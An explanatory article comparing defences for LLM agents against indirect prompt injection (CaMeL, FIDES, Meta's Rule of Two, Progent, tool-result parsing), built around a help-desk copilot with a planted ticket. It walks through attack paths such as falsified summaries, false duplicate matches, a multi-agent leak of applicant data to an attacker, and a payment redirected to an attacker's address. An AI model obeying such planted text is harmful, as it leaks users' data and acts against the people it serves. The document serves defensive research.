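| Agent | What the privileged model learns from outsiders' text | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | the number of reviews and their median scores for support and relevance | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% |
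| Meeting scheduling (GPT-4o) | a list of one-hour slots that suit the other person | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | the type of bug, the likely difficulty, and file and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% |

The shopping and scheduling agents performed no worse, because a few values contained all they needed. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, even though its form offered more than 50 types of bug and a quarantined judge helped choose among three repair plans. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the form leaving out the explanations in the bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to settle on that form.

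To answer "Which is most urgent?", the quarantined model could give each ticket a score from 0 to 10 and a problem type from the company's list. The copilot could then report that 4112 is an outage with a score of 9, but not that the tills have stopped. The outsider can still write a ticket that scores 10. If the quarantined model reads each ticket in a separate call, the planted ticket can change only its own score. If the model reads all 40 together, the outsider may also be able to reduce 4112's score to 0.

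For "Close the duplicates", the quarantined model could compare two tickets at a time and answer yes or no. Forty tickets make 780 pairs, so code would first have to narrow them down, perhaps to pairs with the same problem type. The planted ticket can produce a false yes for any pair that includes it. If the copilot keeps the older ticket in each pair and closes the newer one, an outsider could submit a ticket and get real customers' later tickets closed as duplicates of it. The developer can prevent this by letting the copilot match only tickets from the same signed-in customer.

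Jacob and colleagues leave misinformation out of their threat model but acknowledge that it can do harm. A false bug report might lead the quarantined model to give the location of a password check and select "incorrect conditional logic" as the problem. Every value would be valid, but the agent would then look for something to change in the password check.

### A summary that only the user sees

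When the worker only wants information, the quarantined model can answer in ordinary sentences, as long as they go to the screen and never to the model with the tools. If the worker asks which ticket is most urgent, the host sends the question and all 40 tickets to the quarantined model, and the renderer displays its reply. The worker can learn in one sentence that a shop's tills have stopped, and the planted ticket still cannot trigger the email tool.

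But the outsider can falsify the answer. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email with instructions to produce an empty summary. A worker would probably notice an empty summary, but might well believe a reply that nothing is urgent today, or that the planted ticket is urgent and the customer is waiting for a call on a certain number. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) write in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that controls on an agent's actions do not stop attacks like these, which produce only text.

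The host can limit the damage by asking the model for a separate summary of each ticket and showing it beside the original. The planted ticket can then affect only the summary in its own row. Forty 12-word summaries take about two minutes to read, compared with seven and a half for the full descriptions, but the worker still has to rank the tickets.

For the request "Close the duplicates", the quarantined model can list likely pairs, and the renderer can show the two original tickets side by side with a button to close one. The outsider may get ticket 4112 onto the list. Whether it stays open then depends on the worker reading both tickets before pressing the button.

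### CaMeL: acting on values the planner has not read

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025, lets a copilot act on values that its planning model never sees. The Dual LLM pattern already allowed this but did not check where the values came from. Under that pattern, an attacker who can write in a user's meeting notes can therefore change the address to which the assistant sends a document, an example discussed in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025).

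If the worker asked a CaMeL copilot to close the duplicates, it would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the tickets and stores them under a name.
3. Where the program needs judgement, the interpreter sends the tickets to a quarantined model, which has to answer in a format that the program specifies.
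4. The interpreter tags every value. In the description that *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives, the tags record the value's sources and who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that receives the tool's inputs and their tags and either allows or denies the call. The host can ask the user about a call that the policy does not allow automatically.

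The program might look like this:

```python
tickets = list_tickets(status="open")
pairs = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which tickets report the same fault?",
    tickets, output="pairs of ticket numbers")
for older, newer in pairs:
    close_ticket(newer)
```

No line of the program sends an email, and the planted ticket cannot add one, because the planning model finished the program before the tickets were fetched. The planted ticket can still affect `pairs`. Under a strict policy, the system would ask the worker about every closure, because the ticket numbers depend on strangers' text. A lenient policy would let the outsider close ticket 4112. For "Which is most urgent?", the program would display the quarantined model's answer, which the outsider can falsify as before.

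Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for the undefended agent. They also report that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens, and that no injections within its threat model succeeded.

Other researchers have measured a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, adapted CaMeL's published code and ran it on the whole of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The adaptation may account for part of the difference. Policies also affect the result. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

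Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output, because the planning model has to write code for data it has not seen. A help desk would need to describe its ticket tool's output too.

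CaMeL's tags can also miss a leak. Garby and colleagues give the example of a program that skips a step when a customer's balance is high. CaMeL tags a variable as secret if the step changes it, but not if the program skips the step and leaves the variable unchanged. The untagged variable then reveals that the balance is high. Dongol proves that tags which track data but not the program's branches fail to protect some plans. A ticket cannot insert such code into a CaMeL program, so the danger is that the planning model writes it by accident.

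### When one agent passes text to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical weakness in systems with several agents. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

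The orchestrator and the database agent followed their plans. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as requests from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without either defence, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

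A help desk that uses direct rendering could make the same mistake. If one agent fetches the tickets and sends a summary as a message to another agent that handles email, the planted sentence reaches the second agent as part of a trusted request.

### FIDES: labels decide what the model sees

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, can decide for each field of a result whether the model may read it. An integrity label records whether an untrusted source could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When FIDES combines two values, the result carries the restrictions of both. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is therefore untrusted, and if Ann, Ben and Cai may read one document and Ben, Cai and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cai may read a text based on both.

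The model's context also has a label, which starts as trusted. When a tool returns a result, FIDES leaves in place any field that would not change the context's label and puts the others in variables. For the 40 tickets, the model would see the ticket numbers, statuses and opening times, with a variable name in place of each description. It could tell the worker which ticket has waited longest, which it could not do if it received only "40 tickets displayed".

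The model can learn more about a variable's contents by opening it, which makes the context untrusted, or by having a quarantined model answer a question about them. FIDES labels the answer with its type as well as its source, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer differently from a paragraph.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Under one policy, a consequential action such as a payment is allowed only if neither the choice of tool nor its inputs depend on untrusted data. Under another, information can be sent only to people permitted to read it. Developers can relax these policies for particular inputs, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient's address.

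FIDES can in principle complete any task whose steps the model can plan in advance, even if a quarantined model has to read some of the data. If the next step depends on untrusted text, FIDES can complete the task only when the policy allows that step in an untrusted context or accepts a restricted answer. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES on AgentDojo with an ordinary agent, with and without the policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks each completed with GPT-4o without an attack, and the number of successful injections in a separate test.

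| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% | 0 |

The injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. The policy checks stopped the attacks in both protected agents. Hiding text in variables let FIDES complete more tasks under those checks. Without the checks, 21 injections succeeded against FIDES, because the model could read the text hidden in a variable and still use all its tools.

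FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on the travel tasks, where the policies allow many tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, its travel score rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

Many of the remaining failures were intentional. For example, one banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment. In other cases, the model made its context untrusted by fetching data it did not need. One task succeeded by accident when the agent was asked to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see amounts and dates but not descriptions. It decided a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without checking what the payment was for.

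For "Which is most urgent?", a FIDES copilot could open the descriptions and answer in full. The outsider could falsify the answer, but FIDES would then refuse to send a customer's record anywhere. For "Close the duplicates", the copilot could ask a quarantined model whether each pair of tickets matches. If the policy accepts yes-or-no answers for closing tickets, the outsider can cause false matches, as with Jacob's form. Otherwise, the worker has to approve the closures.

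Microsoft's Agent Framework has included FIDES since May 2026, but developers who use it have to label their data sources correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed version treats unlabelled data as trusted. If the help desk forgot to label its ticket tool, the model would read all 40 descriptions while it still had access to every tool. A test with a planted string would reveal the mistake.

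FIDES can also use many tokens. In tests with agents that operate a computer screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that a version based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while a version based on FIDES added 29.6 times. The FIDES version resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

### Reading everything and then losing powers

A developer can also let the model read every ticket and take away the tools that would make an injection dangerous. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets out a simple policy for this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

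- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, unless it can start a new session with a fresh context. Meta's example is an assistant that reads email, has access to a private inbox and can send messages. The developer can make it safer by letting it read only trusted senders' emails, keeping private data out of its reach, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new.

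A help-desk copilot that reads tickets and customer records has the first two properties, so it must either give up sending email and closing tickets or ask the worker each time. It can still answer "Which is most urgent?" as well as an undefended copilot, explain that 4112's tills have stopped, notice that six other customers installed the same update, and answer follow-up questions. The outsider can still falsify any of these answers. The host must also refuse to load images from addresses that the model has written, because data could leave through such image requests in EchoLeak.

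For "Close the duplicates", the copilot can read the tickets and propose a list, and ordinary code can close the ones the worker approves. The host could instead pass the ticket numbers to a new session that has the closing tool. It should pass only the numbers, since the copilot's notes might contain the planted sentence. The numbers could still be wrong, so the worker should check them first.

Meta allows an agent to change its powers during a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted input through private data to an outside action. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The help desk could not safely give the email tool back while the tickets are still in the context.

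The Rule of Two is easy to explain and needs no labels on individual values, but reading one stranger's ticket restricts the copilot as much as reading 40. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without looking, and that the rule works poorly for background processes, where nobody is there to approve them.

Progent, another system, keeps the tools available but checks each call against rules about which tools and inputs are allowed. Narisetty and colleagues worried that such designs had mostly been tested against fixed lists of attacks, as had the filters that Nasr and colleagues later broke, so they tested Progent with an attack of their own. Because Progent lets a model update its rules as the agent works, the attack presented the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

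In three AgentDojo environments, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the new attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent. The agent ran on a small model, and the new attack's gentler wording may have been less persuasive, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

### Extracting the needed fields with a model

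In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe that tools often return more than an agent needs. An agent looking up an email address may also receive a comments field, where an attacker can put instructions. In their design, the model first specifies the expected data, its format and its limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. Another model call then extracts only that data from the result.

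This does not help when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. A separate check therefore gives the text to the model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the host can reject the text or have the model remove the words that caused the call.

Yu and colleagues combined extraction with this check and tested the combination on AgentDojo. The success rate of the most effective of three standard attacks fell from 26.5 to 0.5 per cent with gpt-oss-120b, and from 29.8 to 0.1 per cent with Qwen3-32B. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed also fell, from 61.9 to 48.5 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 83.5 to 45.4 per cent with Qwen3-32B.

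Those attack rates are very low, but the design cannot guarantee them. The extracting model reads the attacker's text, and only an instruction tells it to keep to the expected format. An injection that overrides this instruction can pass a sentence on to the model with the tools, whereas the form in Jacob and colleagues' design has no field for such a sentence. The three attacks also used fixed wording, so the results do not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

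A false value in the right format can also get through. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user wants to pay Doctor John. Planted text gives an attacker's email address as the doctor's, and the extracting model returns it. The address is well formed and the agent calls no unexpected tool, so neither part of the defence stops the payment.

For "Which is most urgent?", the extracting model would have to pass on enough of each description for the copilot to compare them, and that text could include the planted sentence. For "Close the duplicates", it could return ticket numbers in the correct format, but the outsider might have influenced which ones it chose. The copilot keeps all its tools, so any planted sentence that gets through could still make it email a customer's record.

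### The designs compared

The table assumes that the host works as intended and that the developer has written sound policies and labelled every source correctly.

| Design | What the model with the tools reads | What the design guarantees | What an outsider can still cause | Tasks that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rendering | a fixed acknowledgement | the ticket text cannot influence a tool call | a misleading message in the outsider's own row | display tasks and fixed operations |
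| Restricted types | numbers, yes-or-no values and listed choices | no sentence from a ticket reaches this model | false values, and wrong actions based on them | also judgements that fit into a few values |
| Quarantined summary | a fixed acknowledgement | the ticket text cannot influence a tool call | false or missing statements in the copilot's answer | also judgements that end on the screen |
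| CaMeL | the request and tool descriptions, but no results | the copilot makes only calls that its program contains and the policy allows | a false answer, or a false value in an allowed call | tasks whose steps the model can plan in advance |
| FIDES | trusted fields, and any variable it opens | no tool call breaks the policy | a false answer, or a false value that the policy accepts | tasks planned in advance, and others if the policy or the worker allows the action |
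| Rule of Two, without unsupervised actions | everything | no outside action without approval | a false answer, or an action that the worker approves by mistake | all three kinds, but actions need approval |
| Tool-result parsing | whatever the extracting model passes on | nothing | any action that the copilot's tools allow | all three kinds, with more errors |
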